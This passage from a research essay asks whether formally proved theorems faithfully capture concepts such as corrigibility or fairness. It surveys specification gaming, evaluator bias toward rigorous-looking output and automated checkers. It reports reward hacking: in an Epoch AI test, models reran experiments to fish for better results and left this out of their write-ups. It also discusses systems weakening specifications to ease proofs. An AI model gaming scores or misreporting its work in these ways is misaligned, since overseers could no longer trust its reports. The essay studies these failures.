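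Alexeev had already guarded against such errors before he solved problem 124. In *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, dwohnitmok recounts that Alexeev used Aristotle to formalize a disproof during work on problem 367, but wrote the final statement by hand so that the system couldn't exploit a faulty one. For problem 728, the website's users first reconstructed what Erdős must have intended. Tao described the AI solution that followed as in the spirit of that reconstruction.

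### Specifications for programs

Programmers face a similar problem when an AI system writes a program, a formal *specification* of what the program should do, and a proof that it does so. For a program that sorts a list of names, a specification might require only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The specification must also require that the output contain the same names as the input, which is harder to prove than the ordering.

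Verina, a benchmark that Ye, Song and colleagues released in 2025, tests models on 189 such tasks in Lean. It uses test cases to judge whether a specification rules out wrong outputs and allows right ones. The best model wrote specifications that met both criteria for about half of the tasks, but it completed fewer than 5% of the proofs. CLEVER, also from 2025, requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a human-written one that the model can't see. Both benchmarks measure how well models write specifications. They weren't designed to test whether a model would weaken a specification to make its proof easier, and CLEVER's equivalence requirement removes the opportunity to do so.

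AlphaVerus, a system from 2024, translates verified programs from one language to another, keeps the translations that pass the checker, and uses them as examples for later attempts. A translation with a weakened specification passes more easily, so later attempts could keep copying the weakness. Its designers therefore added a step, explicitly to prevent this kind of gaming, that discards specifications that no longer match the original.

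The evidence for honest mistranslation is very strong, because even careful humans make such errors at high rates. The evidence for selection is also good, since provers have solved misstated versions of problems while better statements of the same problems remained unsolved. None of the Erdős cases shows an AI system choosing a weaker statement because it would be easier to prove.

### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

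The best test so far of whether experts can catch a weak statement comes from quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used the theory for decades, but nobody had proved that it exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked AI proof that it does. The proof doesn't cover the "mass gap", the other half of the million-dollar prize problem about the theory.

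OpenAI gave its material to five outside experts under the physicist David Gross. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes their job as interpreting the result. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem, so the group was unusually well placed to know what the theorem should state. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the code agreed with the informal version of the proof.

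The committee kept the proof private while it did this, which annoyed many mathematicians. *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the committee announced the release of the proof on 9 November, with part of the material still missing. On 25 November the committee released the rest and defended the delay, writing that for a problem like this, a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

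Douglas and colleagues found that the formal theorem offered as the test of OpenAI's claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests of their own, and the submission passed them.

Physicists have general axioms that any quantum field theory should satisfy. A free theory, in which particles pass through one another without interacting, satisfies them too. A theorem that some theory satisfies the axioms would therefore be true and fairly easy to prove, but it would have nothing to do with the strong nuclear force. A formal statement about Yang–Mills theory also has to include properties specific to Yang–Mills.

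The outcome was good for OpenAI because its construction turned out to do more than its formal theorem required. The committee doesn't say how the weaker theorem came about, and either an ordinary slip or a preference for something easier to prove could explain it. For anyone relying on the result, the cause mattered less than the fact that somebody noticed the theorem was weaker, since Lean would have accepted the proof in either case.

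A far less known claim about the same problem shows how little a successful Lean check means without that work. In July 2025, Washburn (2025), in *New Member*, told the Lean forum that he had proved both halves of the prize problem in 9,250 lines, with no gaps and no added axioms, starting from a framework he had developed himself. His theorem says that there is an object with the property "is_pure_su3_ym". The fact that the code compiles is no evidence about the physics until someone has compared the file's definition of that property with what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory.

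### Concepts without an agreed statement

In all these cases, people had something to compare the formal statement with. Erdős's 1996 paper contains the harder version of problem 124. Gross's committee could write stronger tests because physicists largely agree on what makes a theory Yang–Mills. Nobody disputes Buzzard's point that Fermat's Last Theorem isn't about zero.

The target concepts of alignment research have no such reference. Miranda suspects that most of what people care about, including love, can be expressed mathematically, and he may be right that this is possible in principle. But his division of labour, in which software checks the answer and a person checks the question, assumes that the person can recognize the right question. For an idea like corrigibility, experts are still working out what the question is, so checking a proposed definition means doing much of the original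 research.

Lean would not have helped with most of the failures in that research. Nayebi's first theorem had a valid proof even when his definition counted a switch with its wires cut as working, so a faithful Lean translation would have compiled. The theorems about utility indifference would also have compiled, although they are true of an agent that builds machines with no stop function.

Experts also disagree about what to include. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair its shutdown button, while Thornley deliberately chose a narrower target that omits this. Suppose a developer asks an AI system to formalize "accepts shutdown" and prove that some design has the property. If the system leaves out repairing the button, the Lean file would be the same whether it followed Thornley for good reasons or tried the broader definition first and failed to prove anything.

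## Would rewarding rigorous-looking output make AI systems drift further?

What an AI system leaves out of a definition depends partly on what its training rewarded. AI companies train models on scores that people, other models or automatic checkers give to their answers. If those scores favour work that looks rigorous, systems may learn to choose definitions for the theorems they allow. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

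1. Evaluators reward the look of rigour by more than it is worth as evidence of quality.
2. Training moves AI systems towards whatever evaluators reward.
3. In conceptual work, evaluators check the definition less than anything else, so that is where the pressure falls.
4. Correction will not keep pace with output.

The first three premises are about how far each definition drifts, and the fourth is about how many unfaithful definitions build up. Drift could get worse in each paper even if reviewers kept up. Unfaithful definitions could also build up without AI systems drifting any more than people do.

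### Whether evaluators reward the look of rigour

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested the first premise on people. After moving from pure mathematics to social science, he suspected that some of his new colleagues were too impressed by equations. He recruited 200 American adults online, all with a postgraduate degree and some experience of reading research. Each read the abstracts of two well-cited papers, one on food sharing among islanders and the other on how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

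One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence that presented a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects", with an equation adapted from a paper on reaction times. Neither abstract otherwise mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. The abstract with the equation still scored 4.7 points higher on average.

| Area of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
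|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Individual ratings varied widely, so the overall figure has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Training in mathematics or science may have protected people against the effect, though Eriksson didn't test why the groups differed. With 69 people in the mathematics and science group, a real gain of 2 or 3 points would still fit the data.

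Most people who review alignment theory are in that first group, but Eriksson's result doesn't show whether mathematicians make the kind of mistake at issue here. Eriksson's equation was nonsense, and someone who knows mathematics can see that its symbols refer to nothing. The theorems about utility indifference and POWER are true, and their symbols are well defined. Mathematical training helps a reader confirm this, but it doesn't help them notice that a definition has left out repairing the shutdown button.

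Language models now do much of the evaluating. Some judge finished research, and others serve as *reward models*, which learn from people's comparisons of answers how to score a system's output during training. No one seems to have published a repeat of Eriksson's experiment with language models as judges, but several groups have studied how such judges respond to technical or impressive style.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, took answers to ordinary questions and had a model rewrite them with more jargon. For instance, a sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". To separate the effect of jargon from the effect of rewriting, they had the model rewrite each jargon version in plainer words and compared the two rewrites. Reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of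 these pairs, and they chose the jargon version much more often than people did.

*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) compares ChatGPT's scores for 99,277 journal articles with the results of Britain's national research assessment. ChatGPT saw only titles and abstracts. In a sample of 500 articles in clinical medicine, the correlation between sentence length and score was 0.31 for ChatGPT and 0.15 for an expert. The study didn't test cause and effect, and longer sentences may go with better research for some other reason. But in that case, one would expect the expert's scores to correlate with sentence length as strongly as ChatGPT's.

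The most useful design is that of Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*. They took 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers and had a model write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for example by adding grand claims. "Hollow" versions kept the persuasive style and removed the support, and "flawed" ones contained errors of logic. Four general-purpose models, judging without help, gave the version with more substance a higher score in 50% of pairs. When the weaker version also had the more persuasive style, they preferred the better one in 55%. (Ties counted as failures, so these judges did somewhat better than a coin toss.)

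Results varied widely around these averages. Without any background literature, one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, chose substance over style in 94% of pairs, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 1%. Adding literature sometimes lowered the rate. DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 75% to 42% when it also received abstracts relevant to the idea. All of these judges were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the style tested was rhetoric, not mathematics.

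Some evidence points the other way. *Measuring What Matters – or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a language-model system that marks written answers to test scenarios. Padding an answer with a restatement of the scenario made it 77% longer without changing its average mark, and repeating the whole answer lowered the mark. A judge built for one task can evidently learn to ignore some superficial features. But in *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five general models chose answers with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content in 73% to 97% of pairs, compared with 57% for two human annotators.

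The evidence therefore supports the first premise well for surface style and for readers without mathematical training, but the premise is only a reasonable guess for a true theorem attached to a poor definition.

### How training could turn a small bias into a habit

A weak preference in an evaluator can become a strong habit in the system it trains. In the standard model, which Bharadwaj and colleagues also use, a reward model that gives two answers the scores s₁ and s₂ predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

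1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)).

In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train reward models, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people picked that one 54.4% of the time. A reward model that learned only this preference would score the answer with jargon about 0.176 higher, the gap that the formula converts to a 54.4% chance of being picked.

Developers then train a second model to produce answers with high scores. A common method maximizes the average score minus a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the model's original behaviour. At the optimum, the odds of the model choosing the higher-scoring of two answers are multiplied by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. With β = 0.1 and a gap of 0.176, the odds are multiplied by 5.8, so a system that used to write the jargon version half the time now writes it 85% of the time. With β = 0.05, it does so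 97% of the time. People may have slightly preferred the technical answers only because some of them were better, but the trained system writes them nearly always.

Jargon has no effect on a proof checker, but a reward for accepted proofs can favour easy statements even more strongly. The system described earlier made one translation in ten too weak. It could prove 90% of the weak statements but only 5% of the faithful ones, so 9 of its 13 proofs were of weak statements. Developers often train such a system to imitate its own successes. If its next round of translations has the same proportions as those proofs, 69% weak and 31% faithful, then about 98% of its new proofs will be of weak statements, even though no step required an intention to cheat.

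Developers can prevent this by settling the exact statement to be proved before the search for a proof begins. That works for Fermat's Last Theorem, but not when the task is to write the definition, because any reward then has to come from someone's judgement of the definition.

Systems also find ways to improve a score directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's didn't improve performance.

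Both models then reran nearly identical experiments, which lets a useless method look better by luck. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, for example, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. The transcripts show that both models recognized this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted its own. Owen and Bye think this was probably *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, though they say it may partly reflect confusion.

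Repeating an experiment can reveal that its result was luck, but rechecking a proof wouldn't reveal that a researcher had tried ten definitions to get the theorem, because a valid proof gives the same result every time.

The main objection to the second premise is that developers can correct the evaluators. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the rejected answer had more jargon or more of some other superficial feature. This reduced reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no loss on a general test. The improvement was modest, and it required knowing which feature to correct. Jargon is easy to add to an answer, but doing the same for drift would require many pairs of definitions in which the less faithful one has the better theorem.

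### Which part of the work gets checked

The third premise isn't obviously true of current research. If anything, the proof may be the part of a paper that gets the least checking. A definition is short and comes near the beginning, while a proof may run to 50 pages that few reviewers read closely. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tells its reviewers to examine the main arguments but not to verify every line.

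That changes when software checks proofs, and optimists expect the change to help. *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, predicted that referees would spend less time on proofs and more on whether the model and the theorem deserve publication. Miranda's plan to have people check only the statement rests on the same hope.

Whether people will use their time this way is less certain. Miranda was answering colleagues who had noticed the opposite in their own lab. One said models produce text faster than anyone can read it, so people skim it, trust it and move on. Another described students who were sure they had found something but couldn't explain why or catch errors. Miranda admitted to feeling the same temptation. Buzzard's experience with the classification of finite simple groups suggests that even mathematicians don't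 always turn their attention to the statement once the proof is secure.

A direct test would give an AI system an informal concept, ask it for a definition and a theorem, and check the definition against cases the system hadn't seen. The studies of AI research agents so far instead involve experiments on machine-learning systems, where the closest thing to a definition is the choice of what to measure.

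The most careful study is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It took its research questions from two unpublished papers, with the agreement of the researchers who wrote them. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for experiments to write a paper on each question. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

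The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. They went wrong in turning a hypothesis into something they could test. They used small handmade or synthetic datasets, found no effect, and presented this as a substantial result. A handmade dataset stands in for a hypothesis much as a formalization stands in for a concept, and the agents chose stand-ins that were easy to work with. Both agents also gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

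This supports the idea that systems choose convenient substitutes, but counts against the idea that nobody checks them. The authors objected to the choice of data. The AI reviewers that the agents consulted had raised many of the same faults, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and rarely changed the design. The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, so it can't establish how common this is.

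The write-ups in Epoch AI's test were more misleading. According to Owen and Bye, both models barely acknowledged the existing work they had drawn on and described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little. The statements weren't directly false. Owen and Bye found the problem because the task allowed them to measure what each method contributed.

No such measurement exists for a definition of corrigibility. A detailed account of how the definition works would look much the same whether or not the definition matched the concept, and a reader would have to think of the missing case without help. Such definitions are therefore hard to check even when reviewers try, which makes the third premise plausible for conceptual work.

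Some researchers have begun to let AI choose the question too. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system that picks its own question, gets a critique from a different model, and gets a review from a third model before revising the paper. Outside AI reviewers who read only the papers rated all five at or near the standard of a conference workshop. While Fujimura was developing the system, its choice of questions shifted a great deal whenever the short instruction naming the research area was reworded. If AI judges are sensitive to presentation, nobody in a process like this would notice that the question had become easier.

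### More papers than reviewers can read

Theoretical computer scientists have had to deal with the fourth premise in practice. STOC, a leading conference in the field, received about 800 submissions a year in 2025 and 2026. The 2027 committee wrote in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without new rules, and STOC's public list shows 1,665.

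Submissions also rose at two other theory conferences, by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, they rose from 12,000 to 60,000 in two years. ICLR now limits each author to 20 papers, or one if the author has never published at a major conference in the field.

STOC's committee has 99 members. If every paper needs three reviews, 1,665 papers come to about 50 reviews each, against 24 for 800 papers, before outside reviewers take a share. The committee adopted several rules as experiments:

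- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
- An author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes that explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI, and the committee expects them to disclose how.

The talk bears most directly on definitions. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, it should cover the problem and its relevance, the context, the main ideas of the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Someone who can't say why a problem matters will struggle to give such a talk, which should catch some papers whose authors never thought about what their definitions were for. But the talk doesn't have to address whether the definitions fit the ideas they stand for, and a fluent speaker could explain the theorems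 about utility indifference very well.

But Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) warns that the limit of five may hurt students whose adviser is on many papers, and that judging talks may disadvantage non-native English speakers.

Hiring committees make similar judgements. In *How Will We Judge?*, a post on the same blog, Fortnow (2026) writes that AI makes it easier to prove theorems and write papers, and harder to tell what an author contributed. He recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty, who want hiring committees to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards and to test how thoroughly candidates understand them. If committees follow this advice, a long list of theorems will not help a candidate, so candidates will have less reason to choose definitions just because they yield theorems.

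Fortnow's account also suggests that the problem predates AI. Researchers were already dividing their work into the smallest papers a conference would accept, and he repeats a saying that deans can't read but can count. As a department head, he asked candidates to submit a single paper, but he isn't sure someone always read it. Reviewing was unreliable too. Kirgis and colleagues note that in both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees, which disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them.

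AI reviewers could supply the missing labour, and to some extent already do. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an analysis that flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. But if AI reviewers favour the same qualities that AI writers produce, more reviews won't correct more mistakes. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers accepted AI-written papers more often than matched human ones, by 9 to 24 percentage points. Two people compared the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers most favoured the AI paper, and preferred the human paper in 57% of their judgements and the AI paper in 33%. Because the researchers picked the pairs most likely to contain mistakes, this result shows that AI reviewers can be wrong, but not how often they are.

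Most of the many papers being submitted to STOC use definitions that the field settled years ago, so their number is evidence about workload rather than drift. People have always been slow to correct alignment definitions. It took about seventeen months for anyone to find the misplaced incentive in Harms's formula, even though there were few such formulas to read. The fourth premise seems likely to hold for these definitions unless AI systems do much of the correcting.

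### Objections to the argument as a whole

AI systems make it easier to criticize a definition as well as to prove theorems about it. A system can spend an afternoon looking for degenerate solutions, and a search over small cases would probably turn up examples like the destructive system that served as a counterexample to Harms's formula. Mathematicians have already benefited from this. Nobody noticed that Erdős problem 124, as stated, was easier than Erdős had intended until Alexeev ran a prover on it.

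How much AI critics help depends on whether one measures the share of unfaithful definitions or their number. Suppose a field used to produce 10 definitions a year, 3 of them unfaithful, and nobody examined them closely. With AI it produces 100, of which 30 are unfaithful. AI critics reject 60% of the unfaithful definitions and, wrongly, 20% of the faithful ones. That leaves 56 faithful definitions and 12 unfaithful ones. The share of unfaithful definitions has fallen from 30% to about 18%, but there are four times as many of them. A reader who picks a definition at random is better off, but a developer looking for one with a theorem that suits her has more unfaithful ones to find.

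Criticism also has to change something. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, criticism was easy to produce and often right, but the agents responded to it with caveats. A computer can confirm a counterexample to a theorem, but someone has to decide whether a case counts against a definition, as with Armstrong's helper robot, so each new objection requires another decision.

A second objection is that theorems will stop impressing people once anyone can produce them. The rules at STOC and the hiring guidelines suggest that this has started among specialists. But specialists knew how hard theorems were to produce and saw it become easier. Eriksson's participants from the humanities didn't know this, and neither do most of the officials and executives who might read that a system is "provably corrigible". Reward models have a related weakness, because they are trained on people's past comparisons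 and reflect those preferences until someone retrains them.

Developers could also train models on criticism of definitions, and a related result is somewhat encouraging. Ji and colleagues trained a small add-on that identifies the style of an idea and adds a warning to the judge not to reward it. With the add-on, judges preferred the version with more substance 76% of the time, up from 50%, and 90% of the time when the weaker version had the persuasive style. Telling the judges to consider style had barely helped. However, the researchers could produce thousands of labelled examples by deliberately removing substance. The known failures of alignment definitions would fill a few pages, and experts dispute some of them. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes training AI reviewers on records of failed research, which might include rejected definitions, but it describes the benefit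 as untested.

Finally, human researchers already drift, as Turner's regrets about his power-seeking theorems suggest. They have careers to think of and get attached to their work, whereas an AI system has no career to protect and can discard a week's definitions without regret. If AI systems drift less than the people they replace, rewarding them for rigour might only raise their drift to the human level. This objection is the hardest to assess, because nobody has measured how much people drift.

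Together, the objections make it doubtful that AI will lead to worse definitions overall. They are weaker against the narrower claim that a system rewarded for looking rigorous would drift more than the same system rewarded in another way. This narrower claim can be tested, and it is more useful to developers because they choose the reward.

### An experiment

The experiment needs informal concepts, say 40, that have no standard formal definition the model could have memorized. Some could come from everyday life, such as a reliable bus service, and some from alignment, such as an honest progress report. For each concept, a human panel that never sees the AI system's definitions decides in advance whether each of 20 short cases falls under it. Cases the panel can't agree on are kept separate, so that a system isn't marked down for taking one side of a real dispute.

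The system does each task in two forms. In one, it writes the most faithful definition it can and a short essay defending it. In the other, it writes a definition and proves a general theorem about it in Lean. The essay is meant to keep the workloads similar, since a system might otherwise write a worse definition only because the proof took up its effort. A definition's score is the percentage of the panel's cases it classifies correctly, and the difference in scores between the two forms is an estimate of drift.

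The researchers then train copies of the same model with different rewards, for the same number of steps. For one copy, an AI judge scores the whole answer, including any theorem. For the control copy, the same judge scores the answer with the theorem and proof removed. A further copy could earn its reward purely from proofs that Lean accepts. If rewarding the look of rigour amplifies drift, the results might look like this:

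| | With essay | With theorem | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| Control reward | 79% | 71% | 8 points |
| Reward for the whole answer | 78% | 60% | 18 points |

In these invented figures, rewarding the whole answer adds 12 points of drift. Training of any kind adds 2, so the visible theorem accounts for the other 10. If the effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across concepts, testing 40 concepts gives a standard error of about 3 points, which is small enough to detect an effect of 10 points but not one of 3.

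A gap between the two forms could still mean only that theorems distracted the system. To show that ease of proof decided the definition, the researchers would search the system's working for a more faithful draft that it dropped when the proof failed. They could also give the system the best definition from the essay form and see whether it can prove the same theorem. The system's working would be strong evidence outside the laboratory too, if companies published it. Owen and Bye, for example, learned that the reruns were deliberate only because they could read the transcripts.

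A smaller experiment would test only the judges. In some pairs of answers, both would give the same definition, and one would add a true but irrelevant theorem, similar to Eriksson's equation. In other pairs, one answer would give a faithful definition without a theorem, and the other would give an unfaithful definition with an impressive theorem. Including both mathematicians and non-mathematicians would show whether mathematical training protects judges from being swayed by a theorem when the mathematics makes sense.

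Human researchers should also do the main task, with half of them offered a bonus for a theorem. If their drift were also 18 points, the trained system would be no worse than the people it might replace, even though its reward had made it worse than it needed to be. In the last stage, AI critics would send each system a list of cases its definition gets wrong, and the system would revise it. If the system repaired its definitions, giving up the theorem where necessary, that would be good evidence against amplification in practice. The same would be true if the gap between the two forms did not grow as training on the whole answer continued.

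## Checks on whether a definition is faithful

The experiment proposed above scores definitions against cases that a panel settles in advance. A researcher with a new definition, or a reader who doubts one, can do something similar in an afternoon. Fairness is a good concept to practise on, because one popular definition of it is very short. A selection rule is fair, on this definition, if it accepts the same share of applicants from every group:

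P(accepted | group A) = P(accepted | group B).

Computer scientists call equal acceptance rates across groups *statistical parity* or *demographic parity*, and *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) describes it as "seductively straightforward". Calculating it doesn't require knowing who is qualified, and theorems about it are easy to prove. For example, if two rules each accept all groups at equal rates, so does a rule that tosses a coin to choose between them.

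### Six checks on equal acceptance rates

Suppose ten men and ten women apply to a firm for apprenticeships, and four of each are qualified. An obvious place to start is with cases on which nearly everyone agrees. One compares them in both directions, since clearly fair selections should satisfy the definition and clearly unfair ones should not. (Kreisel's squeezing argument is a strict form of this check.)

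| Whom the firm accepts | Rates for men and women | Satisfies the definition? | Fair, in most people's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four qualified men and four qualified women | 40%, 40% | Yes | Yes |
| Six men and two women | 60%, 20% | No | No |
| The four qualified men and four women picked at random | 40%, 40% | Yes | No |
| All eight qualified people, after an unqualified woman withdraws | 40%, 44% | No | Yes |

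The case of the randomly chosen women comes from *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020). On average, only 1.6 of the four women would be qualified. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, describes a nastier version, in which an organization deliberately accepts unqualified members of a group to "justify" discriminating against it later. The problem in the last row is smaller. With ten men and nine women, the acceptance rates can match exactly only if the firm accepts everybody or nobody, but allowing a gap of a few percentage points would fix this. Comparing cases can't reveal a failure that nobody has listed.

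Trying extremes adds cases that people tend to leave off such lists, such as a rule that does nothing, accepts everything or chooses at random. Rejecting all twenty applicants satisfies the definition, because both rates are 0%. Armstrong's helper robot, which reduced an impact penalty to zero, was a similar degenerate solution. The definition could reasonably be defended here on the grounds that rejecting everyone is fair but pointless, but that defence doesn't apply to the women picked at random. A definition with no degenerate solutions can still give the wrong answer in ordinary cases.

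A more powerful check is to optimize hard while satisfying the definition and look at the result. Suppose the firm must fill eight places, hiring men and women at equal rates, and earns 1 unit from each qualified apprentice. A test that identifies qualified men costs 1 unit, and one that works for women costs 3. If the firm tests everyone, it earns 8 − 4 = 4 units. If it tests only the men and picks four women at random, of whom 1.6 are qualified on average, it earns 4 + 1.6 − 1 = 4.6. The firm therefore makes the unfair selection because it is more profitable, even if nobody there wants to discriminate. Its managers may later cite the women's weaker results as a reason to hire fewer of them.

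Optimization also revealed the agent that built an arm to press its own shutdown button when a coin landed tails, and the destructive system that maximized Harms's power formula. But it can reveal only failures that the model contains and that the optimizer is strong enough to find.

Another check is to describe the same situation in different terms and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose five of the ten women have children, and the four women the firm accepts are all among the five who don't. The acceptance rates for men and women are still equal, but the rate is 0% for women with children and 80% for women without. Dwork and colleagues make this point about subsets in general. If every applicant is treated as a separate group, the only options that count as fair are to accept everyone or no one, so somebody has to decide which groups matter. The standby light with eight colours raised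 the same difficulty for counting relabellings. A changed verdict isn't always a fault in the definition, because the new description may include a relevant fact. A bad definition may also give the same wrong verdict under every description.

Many definitions also make an assumption that can be tested by replacing it with something more realistic. Comparing acceptance rates assumes that acceptance is worth the same to everybody. If four of ten men and four of ten women are accepted, but all four men get permanent jobs while three of the four women get three-month contracts, the acceptance rates are equal but the rates for permanent jobs are 40% and 10%.

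The obvious repair, accepting equal shares of the *qualified* men and women, assumes that the firm can tell who is qualified. Suppose its test recognizes all four qualified men but only two of the four qualified women, and the firm accepts everyone who passes. According to its records, it accepted every qualified applicant, but it actually rejected half of the qualified women. The replacement definition is also a model that may be wrong, so passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it.

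Finally, one can remove the word "fair" from the definition and the theorem, give them to a reviewer who has not seen the proof, and ask her what the theorem guarantees and what it would allow. She would write that the firm accepts men and women at the same rate, and she would probably ask how it chooses among the women. A reader who has followed the proof knows why each condition is there and is less likely to ask. The reviewer may still overlook something the text doesn't mention, particularly if she has the same training as the author.

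### What remains in dispute

These results show that a theorem about equal acceptance rates is not a theorem about fairness, but they don't establish what fairness is. Suppose six of the ten men and three of the ten women are qualified, and the firm accepts exactly those nine. Some people will call this fair because equally qualified applicants were treated alike, and others will call it unfair because the women had fewer chances to become qualified. Adding more cases won't settle the question, because the two sides disagree about which cases are fair.

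*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) found this kind of division among twelve people, who supported equal rates in 43.3% of the cases put to them. Seven wanted equal rates for boys and girls, but only three wanted them for children of different ages. One participant worried that the algorithm "would be focused on meeting a number".

Mathematics can make the disagreement more precise. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) describes a theorem about three criteria: groups have equal acceptance rates, equally qualified people have the same chance of acceptance whatever their group, and people who receive the same decision are equally likely to be qualified whatever their group. Except in special cases, a rule can satisfy only one of these, so people still have to decide which they care about most. Soares and Thornley's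 disagreement over whether a shutdownable agent must repair its button is similar. A researcher can reasonably take either side as long as readers know which one the definition expresses.

### How well automated checkers work

Most automated checkers test whether a formal statement matches an English one, not whether the English one captures the concept. If an English sentence and its Lean translation both defined fairness as equal acceptance rates, a perfect checker would report a match, even if that definition misrepresented fairness.

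In *FormalAlign*, Lu, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to score such pairs. The score averages how likely the model is to generate the Lean statement and how similar its internal representations of the two texts are. For every correct pair, the researchers made 21 wrong ones by changing constants, exponents, variable types or equality signs, adding a variable, or swapping in another problem's Lean statement.

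On basic library theorems, 94% of the pairs the model accepted were correct, and it accepted 86% of the correct pairs. On competition problems, these figures fell to 69% and 61%. In a comparison with human experts, the model judged 65% of items correctly and the experts 80%, although the experts needed about three hours for 80 items and the model less than two minutes.

Adding a variable, one of the planted errors, doesn't always make a statement wrong. In Lu and colleagues' example, the added variable is never used, so the theorem's meaning doesn't change. A checker can therefore gain marks for noticing an edit that introduced no error.

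*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors into 28 types, from misused quantifiers to quirks of Lean, such as 3 − 5 = 0 for natural numbers. On planted errors, its model had an F1 score of 0.88, which combines the share of pairs it flags that do contain an error with the share of errors it catches. This is only slightly better than rejecting every pair, which would have scored about 0.86 because about three quarters of the test pairs contained an error. On two collections of naturally occurring errors, the model scored 0.60 and 0.50. It was more useful for diagnosis, giving the right location 75% of the time and a correct repair 73% of the time.

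General-purpose models can do better than this. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) accepted a translation only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10. This rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations, while the older tool LeanScorer agreed on 45. The majority agreed with 44 of the rule's 46 acceptances and 10 of its 13 rejections.

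Back-translation automates review by someone who hasn't seen the proof. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) have one model describe a formal statement in English without seeing the original request, and a second model compare that description with the request. In one example, a program was supposed to remove the first element of a list. The first model's description of the specification mentioned "all elements except the last one", which exposed the mistake.

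A third of the 3,234 test items are harmless rewrites, so a checker can't do well just by spotting edits. The score is the average of the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of unfaithful ones caught. Across four formal languages, back-translation scored 88% to 93%, against 80% to 84% for a single model that saw both texts. When the describing model could see the request, the share of unfaithful statements caught fell by 6 to 9 points, presumably because the request biased its description.

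The advantage depends on the judge. With the strongest judge Amster and colleagues tried, a version of the method beat a single call with the same instructions by at most a point. They also cite an earlier study in which back-translation did worse than direct comparison, with an F1 score of 0.65 against 0.85. In two of their four languages, most of the unfaithful statements were negations of the correct one, which are easy to catch.

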